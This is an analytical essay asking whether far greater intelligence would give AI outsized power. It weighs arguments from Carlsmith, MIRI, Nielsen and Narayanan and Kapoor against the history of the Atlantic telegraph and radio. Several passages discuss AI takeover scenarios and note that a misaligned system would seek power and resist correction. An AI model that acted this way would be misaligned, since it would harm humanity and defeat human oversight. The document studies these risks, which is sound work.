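# Would far greater intelligence bring outsized power? What the history of technology can and cannot show

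## What is being claimed about intelligence and power?

Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how much machines that think far better than any human, or the people who run them, could change the world. Some expect effects far out of proportion to the computers and money such a system would start with. Others expect a useful technology that spreads slowly, runs into the same obstacles as earlier ones and leaves people in charge. Both sides appeal to the history of technology. Those who expect large effects cite telegraphs, synthetic chemicals and aircraft, which did things that earlier generations thought impossible, while the doubters cite the decades of experiment, investment and collective effort behind the same inventions.

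Arguments that greater intelligence would bring greater power usually start with our own species. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cites Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as signs that humans control their environment in a way no other animal does, and he attributes that control largely to the human mind. He takes seriously the danger that a better mind would have even more control, including over us, but he doesn't think the argument from the human example is conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees. A single human without tools or schooling would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so some of the power that seems to come from intelligence may come from inherited technique and large groups.

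### Intelligence and superintelligence

Intelligence, in this debate, is the ability to learn, predict, plan and solve problems across many kinds of task. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, ground the idea in a formal measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. Let an agent π act in an environment μ, which includes a rule for handing out rewards, and let V(π, μ) be the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. Its intelligence is then

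Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute this score exactly, and the ideal agent that would maximise it could not run on any real computer. Its use is conceptual: intelligence becomes a matter of degree, and the human level is one point on the scale with nothing special about it.

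In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) define intelligence by two kinds of work it does, prediction and steering. Prediction can be scored objectively. If forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, their best policy is to report the odds they actually believe, so good forecasters with the same evidence tend towards the same answers. Steering means bringing about an outcome by planning, designing and getting round obstacles. Those who are equally good at it can still pursue different outcomes, as when two generals of equal skill fight for opposite ends.

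Both definitions count success at getting results as part of intelligence. If being intelligent *means* steering the world well, then "more intelligence brings more power" is close to true by definition, and no evidence from the history of technology could count against it. Carlsmith avoids this problem by using the word only for abilities such as planning, learning, deducing and remembering, and he excludes "achieving objectives". His narrower definition leaves open how much better thinking adds to what an agent can do. The Legg–Hutter score also leaves this open, because an agent's average score over all computable worlds does not settle how far it would get in this one.

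Kevin Kelly (2017), a technology writer and a founding editor of *Wired*, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Carlsmith answers that the quality of a house has many dimensions too, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. This answer seems right for large gaps in intelligence but less helpful for small ones, where a system may be far ahead of people at one task and behind at the next.

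The claim concerns a very large gap in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task people care about. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in a tenth of the time or less. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it does not qualify because it excels in only one domain. The definition covers only performance at tasks, so a system could meet it and still lack a laboratory, a factory or anyone's permission to use either.

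Genewein and colleagues add that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. The speed of light, the energy cost of computing and the time that experiments take would limit it, as they do everyone. But they concede that knowing these limits rarely settles concrete questions, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. General theory leaves a wide range of possibilities between what people can do now and what is impossible, which is one reason to look at how earlier inventions came about.

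### Power, and when it is disproportionate

Power is the ability to bring about chosen effects, including when others oppose them. Carlsmith's definition is similar but focuses on means. It counts anything that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment, such as money, computing capacity or political influence.

The phrase "in a given environment" matters. In an interview quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that power is "not just a property of the AI system itself" but also of the environment in which people deploy it. The same model has more power when its users connect it to a bank account and a chemistry laboratory than when it can only answer questions. Narayanan concludes that people can limit a system's power by controlling its environment. Much of the dispute is about whether they could keep doing so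 if the system planned better than they do.

Disproportionate power means effects far larger than an agent's starting resources would suggest. A large army that overruns a small neighbour has power, but superior intelligence isn't needed to explain the result. Someone who starts with a laptop and modest savings and within a year decides what a government does has disproportionate power. A superintelligence that ran from its first day in an enormous data centre, with millions of customers, would have large resources before it did anything clever, so its effects would have to be larger to count as disproportionate. The boldest forecasts are of effects that would look like magic. They would break no physical law, but onlookers could not have predicted them or recognised their cause, much as a medieval craftsman with plans for an air conditioner could not have foreseen that it would produce cold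 air.

### Four steps

The claim that far greater intelligence would bring disproportionate power packs together four claims that people often argue about as one.

1. Possibility: useful things remain undiscovered. Physical law allows materials, machines, medicines and strategies that nobody has yet thought of.
2. Discovery: better thinking can find them, without so many slow experiments that the thinking hardly matters.
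3. Construction: someone can build them at scale, with real materials, energy, labour and time.
4. Control: having them gives control over outcomes, even against people who resist.

Each step depends on the ones above it, so doubts compound. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). But this arithmetic can mislead, because a superintelligence would not need every undiscovered possibility to pass through all four steps. A few with large effects might be enough. MIRI's *The Problem* makes this point about a hostile system, which could prepare many approaches at once and would need only one to work. The failure of any one imagined invention is therefore weak evidence against the claim, and much stronger evidence comes from obstacles that nearly all inventions share, such as the time it takes to build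 factories.

A person can accept some steps and reject others. Suppose the invention is a material that carries electricity without loss at room temperature. Ana, who designs power grids, accepts possibility and discovery. She is sure that such a material exists and that a superintelligence could identify it from quantum theory and a few tests. But she doubts rapid construction and control, because she thinks that turning the material into cable and rewiring a continent would take thirty years, and that its owner would end up as a rich supplier who pays taxes and answers to the courts. Ben, who runs a furnace in a materials laboratory, agrees that the material is possible but doubts discovery. He has seen too many promising compounds fail to believe that reasoning alone would pick out the right one. He does accept control, since he thinks that if one government had the material and the factories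 to make it, its rivals would soon have to obey it. Ana and Ben would both say that superintelligence would not bring outsized power, but for almost entirely different reasons.

### Who holds which view

Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president (AI Frontiers' summary of their book, 2025), hold all four steps in a strong form. They expect a superintelligence to out-invent humanity quickly and then defeat it, and they think this would be the default result of building one. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), also expects very large effects, but uneven ones. He thinks machines will advance quickly where accurate theories already exist and will have to wait for observation where they don't. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October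 2024). He rejects both instant transformation and the idea that superior intelligence would add little, and asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are in each field. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that society sets the pace of change. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed life without escaping human control. In his slides for a talk on it, Narayanan expects the transformation to unfold "over decades". Kelly is the most sceptical about what thought alone can do. He coined "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems such as cancer without the accompanying work.

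These writers disagree less about possibility than about the other three steps. None of them argues that invention is nearly finished. Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that testing takes time, and MIRI grants in its statement that a civilisation thinking ten thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology ten thousand times faster. The writers disagree about how much delay would remain once a very capable mind set about reducing it.

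### Where AI stands in December 2026

Superintelligence may be near enough for the question to matter in practice. Genewein and colleagues, whose report now covers results up to November 2026, describe AI systems that already do the kind of work that used to occupy teams of specialists. These systems have proved new results in mathematics and translated a 500,000-line software project from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They have also found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on which much of the internet runs. The work on Linux bears most directly on power, because each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain far more control over it.

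The inputs to AI are growing fast. Each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of the algorithms about 3 times. The product is roughly 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They also cautiously assume that costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that needs a billion dollars of computing today would need just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

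Present AI systems exceed human ability in many respects, but they are still weak at learning continuously from experience, completing very long tasks and planning robustly, and none is superintelligent. Their most striking achievements are in mathematics and software, where a computer can check an answer at once. These achievements are good evidence that AI can make discoveries in those fields, but much weaker evidence that it can build or control things.

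### Why it bears on catastrophic risk

Most accidents with technology are passive. A melted-down reactor does terrible damage, but as Carlsmith observes, the contamination isn't trying to spread. A capable system with the wrong objectives would have reasons to gather power and resist correction, because power helps with almost any objective. The damage it could do depends on how much power good planning can win. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

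Takeover by machines is only one of the dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, also lists takeover by whichever people control a superintelligence, and new destructive technologies such as engineered pathogens and drone swarms. Either kind of takeover requires every step in the chain, including control, but a destructive technology could do harm without the control step. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which one person could cause destruction on a vast scale. If such a recipe exists, a machine finds it, and it can be followed in a garage, one person could do that harm without anyone taking control. So even someone who rejects the control step altogether, as Ana does, still has reason to worry about destructive technologies.

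These disagreements also lead to different proposed remedies. MIRI's researchers, who expect no defence to hold against a superintelligence, want an international ban on building one until researchers know how to make it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is time to adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they urge governments to invest in resilience, with defences spread across society so that safety does not depend on a single chokepoint.

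## Why expect a far more capable mind to do things that look like magic?

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave the idea its best-known form: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." He published this sentence, Clarke's third law, in a letter to *Science* in 1968, and added it to his essay "Hazards of Prophecy: The Failure of Imagination" when he revised his book *Profiles of the Future* in 1973. Readers often misdate the sentence to the book's 1962 edition, where the essay first appeared without it. In that edition, Clarke gave the name "Clarke's Law" to a different claim, that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible.

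People who expect magic from a superintelligence rely on both laws. They think we are poor judges of what is impossible and might not recognise a powerful technique even if we saw it.

### Plans we could not recognise

Yudkowsky makes this idea more precise in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if we cannot foresee everything it might do. Sometimes this is only because we haven't thought of a strategy that we would immediately recognise as good if someone suggested it. Yudkowsky reserves the term "strong" uncontainability for agents that know facts we don't and can use them to form plans we wouldn't recognise as good even if we saw them.

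The medieval air conditioner is his example. An 11th-century reader who wants to cool his house could follow a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of the machine, which shows a sealed loop of pipe, half indoors and half outdoors, with a pump and no cold water anywhere. The fact he lacks is that compressing a gas heats it and letting it expand cools it. With that fact, the design makes sense: the pump squeezes the gas until it is hotter than the air outside, the gas loses heat to that air, and when it expands again indoors it is colder than the room and draws heat out of it. (In a modern machine the fluid also condenses outdoors and boils indoors, which moves far more heat.)

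This reader has a sound mind, and someone could probably teach him the principle in an afternoon with a bicycle pump, which grows warm as you use it.

### Tic-tac-toe and the real world

How much a far more capable mind could surprise us depends on the field in which it acts. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, so two players can fill them in at most 9! = 362,880 orders. Anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw, even against a superintelligence.

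A domain is rich relative to us if it has too many possible strategies, arranged too irregularly, for us to find all the best ones, and if we don't know enough about how it works to prove that a given result is out of reach. Abstract chess meets the first condition but only partly meets the second, because its rules let us prove that many results are impossible. Chess between two people in a room is much richer, because a player can also choose the move most likely to confuse this particular opponent, or bribe him, drug him, or switch the pieces when he looks away. Even the tic-tac-toe machine is safe only while it is confined to the board. If it could reach the internet, as Arbital points out, it could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

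If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So a better player must be partly unpredictable to you. But a worse player can also surprise you, by trying options you don't consider. Researchers once used an evolutionary algorithm (a program that varies designs at random and keeps the best) to make an oscillator out of transistors, and the resulting circuit worked as a radio. Nobody would call that program more intelligent than an engineer, so a surprising result from a machine is weak evidence of superior intelligence.

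Yudkowsky's working rule, which is more cautious than his reputation might suggest, is to give any superintelligence with more than a very restricted set of options at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable.

The world's richness means that we cannot rule out surprising strategies, but it doesn't show that there are any worth having. Nobody has tried every recipe for bread, so nobody can prove that none is ten times better than the best we know, but it would be odd to conclude that one is. We need some evidence that people have missed powerful strategies in the past to think that we are missing some now.

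### The appeal to the past

Yudkowsky and Soares draw on history in "We'd Lose", a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that Quirk reviews at some length in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Their best guess is that a superintelligence would attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", because that has usually happened when groups with unequal technology met. Their main example is the Aztecs, whatever part guns really played in the conquest of Mexico. Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, quotes their description of a gun as the Aztecs might have heard of it: "a stick where they point it at you and you die". They also imagine teaching an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator, an example similar to Yudkowsky's air conditioner.

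The book's forecasts rest on a distinction between hard calls and easy calls. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after you drop it into hot water, but anybody can predict that the ice will melt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* quotes the passage that applies this distinction to technology. If something looks possible under the laws of physics, it is fairly easy to predict that someone will eventually do it, but much harder to predict when. Lawfare's review of the book supports an earlier step in the argument, that superintelligence can be built, by pointing out that aircraft, nuclear weapons and rockets once seemed unattainable although physics permitted them.

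Nielsen has better examples, because they concern matter rather than war.

Fire would sound ludicrous to someone who had never seen it. It chars whatever it touches, keeps itself going, moves at great speed and can destroy an area the size of a country. Superconductivity, in which a current flows through a cold enough metal without resistance, would sound ludicrous too.

Nuclear fission is the most telling case. Nielsen (2024) recalls in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry. Someone who knew only the chemistry of explosives would have no reason to expect this to destroy a city. The missing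 facts were that a uranium nucleus can split, and that it then releases neutrons which can split others. If each fission causes two more, the eightieth generation involves 2^80 nuclei, or about 10^24, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

Nielsen suspects that much of the disagreement about what remains to be discovered comes from training. Physicists and chemists develop a sense of how much potential is hidden in matter, while economists develop a sense of scarcity, though he admits that neither feeling is an argument.

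In *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, the pseudonymous writer Expertium argues that some living people already do things that seem impossible. Trevor Rainbolt, a star player of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a photograph was taken, has identified Indonesia from a picture of plain blue sky. Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot panorama of New York after twenty minutes in a helicopter. Magnus Carlsen has played ten chess opponents at once while blindfolded, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the telephone. Expertium also cites Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who ran a drug empire from prison. Expertium concludes that if human brains can do this much, we should expect far stranger things from a superintelligence.

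Readers of the essay objected that Rainbolt's videos show his best guesses and that he credits much of his skill to practice. They also objected that strong chess players already hold positions in their heads, so playing blindfold is a smaller step for them than it looks, and that surrounded bank robbers have good reasons to surrender. These are fair points, and they leave Expertium with the narrower claim that long practice in one field can let a person do things outsiders think impossible. The dispute is over whether general intelligence would do the same across many fields at once.

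### The argument in premises

Put together, the case runs like this.

1. At many times in the past, physical law allowed powerful techniques that people of the day could not have listed, and in some cases could not have recognised from a plan.
2. We are in the same position: powerful techniques remain unknown to us, and some of them depend on facts we haven't discovered.
3. A far more capable mind would find some of these techniques long before we would.
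4. Some of what it found would have large effects, and it would be able to use it.
5. So a far more capable mind would probably do things that have large effects and look like magic to us.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second is a reasonable induction from it, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if discoveries had run out in our lifetimes.

The historical examples help least with the third. We have nine more centuries of accumulated observation and trial than the 11th-century reader, but there is no reason to think we have better brains. His bafflement shows what a gap in knowledge can do. Defenders reply that intelligence turns observations into knowledge, so a much better mind would quickly open up such a gap. Perhaps it would, but Nielsen counts the need for experiment among three barriers that such a mind would still face.

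### Unknown possibilities and named ones

Past surprises are evidence that unknown possibilities existed, but not evidence for any particular one. Someone in 1850 who expected the next century to bring astonishing machines would have been right, but would have had no more reason to expect radio than teleportation. Similarly, the air conditioner example doesn't make it more likely that a superintelligence could build the tiny molecular machines in Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story, so that claim needs separate evidence.

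Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, an online supplement to their book, they call the technologies they name speculative, and say it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would come close to the physical limits. AI Frontiers reports that their favourite comparison is with the chess program Stockfish. We can be sure that it will beat any human player without being able to predict its moves.

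The comparison is less helpful than it looks. We trust Stockfish to win because it plays under fixed rules and has a long record of beating people. We have no record of contests with superintelligences, and a rich domain leaves the rules of such a contest open. Johnson sees the book's vagueness about means as a weakness, and quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's complaint that its parables are "a poor substitute for arguments". The book itself gives an example of a prediction that seemed easy but failed. Vesna Vulović was in an airliner that broke up in mid-air in 1972, and anyone would have predicted her death, but she survived.

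A better reply is that we can sometimes show that a thing is possible before anyone knows how to make it. The supplement *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* gives two examples. Birds proved that flight was possible centuries before anyone built an aeroplane. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that, at 100 atoms per bit, all the books in the world would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew this density was possible because DNA uses only about fifty atoms per bit. The books came to about a petabit (10^15 bits), and a two-terabyte memory card now holds about a fifty-seventh of that. Feynman did not know how engineers would shrink storage, but he was right that it would shrink and about how much room there was to shrink it.

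However, a machine's achievement would not look much like magic if we could already show it was possible with a living example or a calculation. We can offer no such support for the techniques that would baffle us, so the more magical the forecast, the more it has to rest on bare induction from past surprises.

### Perpetual motion and the elixir of life

That induction also suffers from survivorship bias. People remember the inventions that worked and the experts who dismissed them, but seldom the much longer list of marvels that came to nothing or the experts who correctly predicted those failures. Suppose the leading scientists of some period declared a hundred things impossible and were right about ninety-five. If later writers retell only the five mistakes, their readers will conclude that experts are nearly always wrong about impossibility, which is more or less what Clarke's first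 law says. Isaac Asimov proposed a correction in 1977. He wrote that when the public rallies with great fervour to an idea that distinguished elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

Perpetual motion is the standard example. For centuries inventors offered machines that would run for ever without fuel, and all of them failed. Defenders of the argument can easily reply that such machines violate the conservation of energy, and that the premises cover only what physics allows.

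Alchemy is a harder case for Yudkowsky and Soares. In a passage that Quirk quotes, they use it to warn about overconfident AI developers. Alchemists sold potions for eternal life that at best did nothing and sometimes killed the customer. But alchemists also believed that matter held enormous powers which a wise enough person could unlock, and nobody in 1600 could have said which of their hopes physics allowed. One element can in fact be changed into another, and physicists have made gold this way, in minute amounts and at great expense. The elixir of life still doesn't exist. We are in a similar position with many proposals today, because no known law forbids them and no calculation shows that they would work.

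The defenders can also repeat that a few successes would be enough, and a mind able to sort through thousands of candidates would presumably waste less time on failures than the alchemists did. This is enough to defend the second premise, which claims only that some powerful techniques remain to be found. It doesn't support any estimate of how many there are, or justify counting "experts once said the same about aircraft" as evidence for whatever is under discussion.

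### "You are too dumb to see how"

Critics of these forecasts often say that a particular feat is physically impossible, or at least that nobody can explain how it would be done. Others reply that we can't explain it because we aren't clever enough. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discusses this exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025). He writes that anything can look impossible to someone "800 IQ points too dumb to figure it out". A chimpanzee up a tree, for example, might feel safe from humans because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

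He offers a good argument on the sceptics' side. Human imagination may be unlimited even if human intelligence is not. We can't build starships, but we tell stories about them, so if a superintelligence built one, we would be impressed but not baffled. Maybe nothing it could build would baffle us as a helicopter baffles a chimpanzee.

Alexander then looked for evidence by giving OpenAI's model o3, new at the time but long since surpassed, a series of photographs and asking where each was taken. All but the first were his own old pictures that had never been online, and he removed hidden data that might have revealed the location. From a photograph of rocks on a Himalayan trail, o3 identified the location in Nepal to within 8 kilometres. It placed a featureless plain in the correct region on the border of Texas and New Mexico, though its more specific guess was about 110 miles off. It failed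 on a college bedroom, a close-up of a lawn and Alexander's old house in Michigan, which it placed in Minnesota. For a photograph of the Mekong river that showed only a brown rectangle, its first guess was the Ganges and its fourth was the Mekong.

The experience left Alexander slightly calmer because, as far as he could tell, o3 was using clues that a person could understand, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of the sky, and it couldn't place the truly impossible pictures. Readers who repeated the test had mixed results, which he collected in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. For one reader, o3 named the exact resort in a photograph from Costa Rica but guessed Japan for a photograph taken in Illinois. That reader noticed that o3 did best at tourist spots, where people take many pictures. Others pointed out that top human players are about as good. Alexander replied that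 this may only move the puzzle from o3 to those players. If Rainbolt can really do what he seems to do, then he is the helicopter engineer, and the rest of us failed to predict what even a human could do.

He also worries that his calm came too easily, since any feat may look like "simple pattern-matching" once it has happened. This makes it hard to settle the matter by watching AI systems improve, but the test at least gives observers something to check, which is whether people can follow the method after they have seen the result.

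As a general defence, "you are too dumb to see how" could equally support the claim that a superintelligence will read minds or cure every disease within days. It could also support the opposite view, since we may be too dumb to see what would stop the machine. Nielsen accepts that people may reasonably ask for detail. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they made specific claims about which materials would undergo fission and why. But Nielsen thinks the same demand cannot be met here, because any route to catastrophe that we can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. He is right that this makes a conclusive case hard to build on either side. Still, a good reason for lacking evidence doesn't replace the evidence, and Nielsen himself warns that a compelling story can be false.

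### Surprise is not the same as power

Whether something looks like magic depends on who is watching, and it can look like magic without giving anyone much power. A coin trick baffles a child but changes nothing. An air conditioner would have astonished people in the 11th century, but it only makes a room more comfortable. Ten thousand extra horsemen would have puzzled nobody at the time, but they would have mattered far more to a ruler.

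Expertium's examples support this. One commenter said that he could match Wiltshire with a camera and Carlsen with a chess program, and that secretly having both abilities would not make him "god emperor". Guzmán was the only person on the list with real power over others, and he had money for bribes, loyal associates and a brother who ran the cartel while he was in prison.

Defenders can reply that their case for danger doesn't depend on magic. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, as AI Frontiers summarises it, even a machine no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would beat us, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* likewise starts from systems with "human-like research and planning abilities" that coordinate against us. If these arguments succeed, the case for danger doesn't need the examples of the air conditioner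 and the Aztecs.

An observer's ignorance also matters a great deal when he is trying to defend himself. A guard who searches visitors for knives will wave through a vial of poison if he has never heard of poison. Surprise adds to the visitor's power here, but only because the poison works. Yudkowsky and Soares grant in another supplement, *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, that gains in intelligence "may not always translate directly into gains in power", and they rely instead on the size of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. That gap is large, but our species took a very long time to turn it into helicopters. The history of particular inventions can help show how much of that time better thinking could have saved.

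## What does the history of long-distance communication show?

In the early 1850s, urgent news from London took about ten days to reach New York by steamship. A message now crosses in about three hundredths of a second. Undersea cables, radio, error-correcting codes and optical fibre account for most of the improvement in what people can send, how fast and to whom. Each owed something to a theorist who worked out on paper what ought to be possible, so the four are a good test of how much people can work out by thinking before they have to build something and test it.

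### The Atlantic cable

An undersea telegraph cable of the 1850s was a copper wire inside a coat of gutta-percha, a natural latex, with iron armour on the outside. Telegraphers found that a sharp signal sent into a long cable arrived late and smeared out, an effect they called retardation. The Glasgow physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, explained why in a letter of October 1854, which he published the next year as *The Theory of the Electric Telegraph* (1855). The copper and the sea water, with insulation between them, store electric charge, and a current has to fill each stretch of cable before much of it reaches the next. Let v be the voltage at a distance x along the cable, k the resistance of each mile, and c its capacitance, the charge that a mile soaks up per volt. Then

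k · c · ∂v/∂t = ∂²v/∂x²

Joseph Fourier had already solved this equation for heat spreading along a solid bar, so Thomson could use his solutions. They imply that the delay is proportional to k × c × L², where L is the cable's length. A cable twice as long has twice the total resistance and twice the total capacitance to charge, so the delay is four times as long. According to the University of Glasgow, a single impulse sent over thousands of miles might take ten seconds or more to reach full strength at the far end.

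A 300-mile cable under the Black Sea carried about five words a minute. Thomson concluded in 1855 that an Atlantic cable, at six times the length, would be 36 times as slow unless it was also six times as thick, which would take 36 times as much copper and gutta-percha per mile. The historian Bruce Hunt (2020), in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, remarks that all the investors could do this multiplication, though few could follow the equations behind it.

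Cyrus Field, the American paper merchant behind the Atlantic project, badly needed an answer to this. He got one from Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments. Whitehouse called Thomson's law "a fiction of the schools" and published measurements against it, which showed a delay of 0.79 seconds through 498 miles of wire and 1.42 seconds through 1,020 miles. For roughly double the length, the law seemed to require a fourfold increase in delay, but Whitehouse had found less than a twofold increase. Field's company made him its electrician.

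Thomson replied that the result depended on the batteries, the receiving coils and the sensitivity of the instruments, and that Whitehouse's figures fitted the theory once he allowed for these. But he also had to admit that he had based his forecast on a misleading measurement, the speed of the Black Sea cable, which was slow mainly because its operators' instruments were poorly chosen and badly adjusted. By his new calculation, that cable could have carried about 100 words a minute, so an Atlantic cable of ordinary thickness might manage a letter every three and a half seconds, which was enough to make money. His equation was right, but the misleading measurement had made his forecast too low by a factor of about twenty.

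Reputation was not a reliable guide to who was right either. Michael Faraday, the leading electrical authority of the day, told a meeting of engineers in January 1857 that a thicker wire would delay signals more. A thicker wire does take more charge, but he overlooked its lower resistance, which more than makes up for this. Thomson had assumed, like nearly everyone, that one pure copper wire conducts about as well as another. When he measured some that year, the best supplier's wire conducted nearly twice as well as the worst supplier's. By July, when the directors gave him £15 to test more samples, the manufacturers had already finished 2,500 miles of cable from wire that had not been selected for conductivity.

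Several people in Field's company knew of a better design but didn't have the money for it, so listening to the wrong man doesn't fully explain the company's failure. Charles Bright, the chief engineer, later said he had wanted nearly four times as much copper per mile, and Thomson knew that a thicker core would carry signals faster. Field had raised £350,000 and promised a working telegraph by the following summer, while the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel reportedly thought doing the job properly would take about £2 million, close to what it eventually cost. Even Whitehouse asked for three months to test samples, and by his account Field dismissed the request with "Pooh, nonsense".

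The expeditions lost or abandoned the cable on five attempts before two ships landed its ends in Ireland and Newfoundland on 5 August 1858. Whitehouse's automatic receivers hardly worked, and the longest complete word that one of them recorded in Ireland was "be". The operators switched to Thomson's mirror galvanometer, in which a feeble current turned a tiny magnet with a mirror on it, moving a spot of light along a scale. A 99-word message from Queen Victoria took more than sixteen hours, though transmission was interrupted for much of that time while Whitehouse's men hauled up cable in the harbour to look for a fault. Whitehouse had also been sending pulses of probably thousands of volts from five-foot induction coils. These most likely enlarged flaws in insulation that summer heat and rough handling had already damaged, and the cable had stopped working by early September.

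So Thomson's law did not kill it. Bad insulation did, and his equation assumed perfect insulation.

Engineers spent much of the next eight years taking measurements. In 1861 Thomson and the engineer Fleeming Jenkin started a committee that gave electricians shared units, including the ohm and the volt, as Not Even Past's *To Rule the Waves* describes. *Experimental Researches on the Transmission of Electric Signals Through Submarine Cables* (1862) reports Jenkin's tests of Thomson's theory on some 2,200 nautical miles of coiled cable. When an operator pressed the key, the spot of light at the far end stayed still for a moment, shot along the scale, then crept to its final position, reaching it after fifty seconds. Doubling the battery made the current stronger but no quicker to arrive. If the operator sent more than fifty dots a minute, the receiver showed only a steady current.

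Jenkin concluded that every cable has a maximum signalling rate that no "ingenious contrivance" can exceed. He also found that ordinary practice fell far short of it, because each signal ran into the next. By adjusting the length of each contact with a strip of punched paper, he removed most of the confusion, and he reckoned this could raise the useful rate at least fourfold. His results fitted Thomson's theory well but not perfectly. The current took longer to settle than the theory predicted, partly because the resistance of gutta-percha rises by more than 60 per cent while it is electrified, which nobody knew in 1854.

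The *Great Eastern*, the largest ship afloat, lost a new cable in mid-ocean in 1865 and landed another on 27 July 1866. The 1866 cable had nearly three times as much copper per mile as the 1858 cable and carried about eight words a minute, or roughly four bits a second at five bits per character. Before the 1866 cable, prices on the London and New York stock exchanges lagged each other by ten days. *The Atlantic Telegraph Cable and Capital Market Information Flows* (Hoag 2006) finds some evidence that the lag then fell to zero. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates that the 1858 cable alone increased message speed by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate.

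This jump was in the time a message took, not in how much people could send. A steamship carrying 20,000 letters of 1,000 characters each moved about 100 million bits, which averages more than 100 bits a second over a ten-day crossing. The mail carried more bits per second than the telegraph for a long time.

### Radio

Thomson was working on a problem that telegraph companies already had. But when James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electricity and magnetism in 1865, nobody was waiting for the technology it led to.

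Experimenters knew that a changing magnetic field produces an electric field. Maxwell added, mostly on theoretical grounds, that a changing electric field produces a magnetic one. Each can then regenerate the other, and the disturbance travels as a wave with speed

v = 1/√(ε₀μ₀)

where ε₀ and μ₀ are constants that a physicist can obtain from experiments on charges and currents, without using light at all. With modern values, v comes to about 300,000 kilometres per second, which is the speed of light. Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. For the electrical side of the comparison he relied on measurements by Wilhelm Weber, on which Thomson had also drawn in 1856 to correct his Black Sea estimate. Maxwell's equations allow waves of any length, including waves metres or kilometres long that no eye can see.

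Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves in Karlsruhe in 1887 and 1888. He used an induction coil to make sparks jump between two metal rods, so that charge surged back and forth tens of millions of times a second. Across the room, tiny sparks jumped a gap in an unconnected loop of wire. By moving the loop, he found the places where waves reflected from a metal sheet cancelled the incoming ones. This gave him the wavelength, which he multiplied by the frequency to get a speed close to that of light. The physicist Oliver Lodge, whom Hunt quotes in *Imperial Science*, declared in January 1889 that optics now belonged to electricity.

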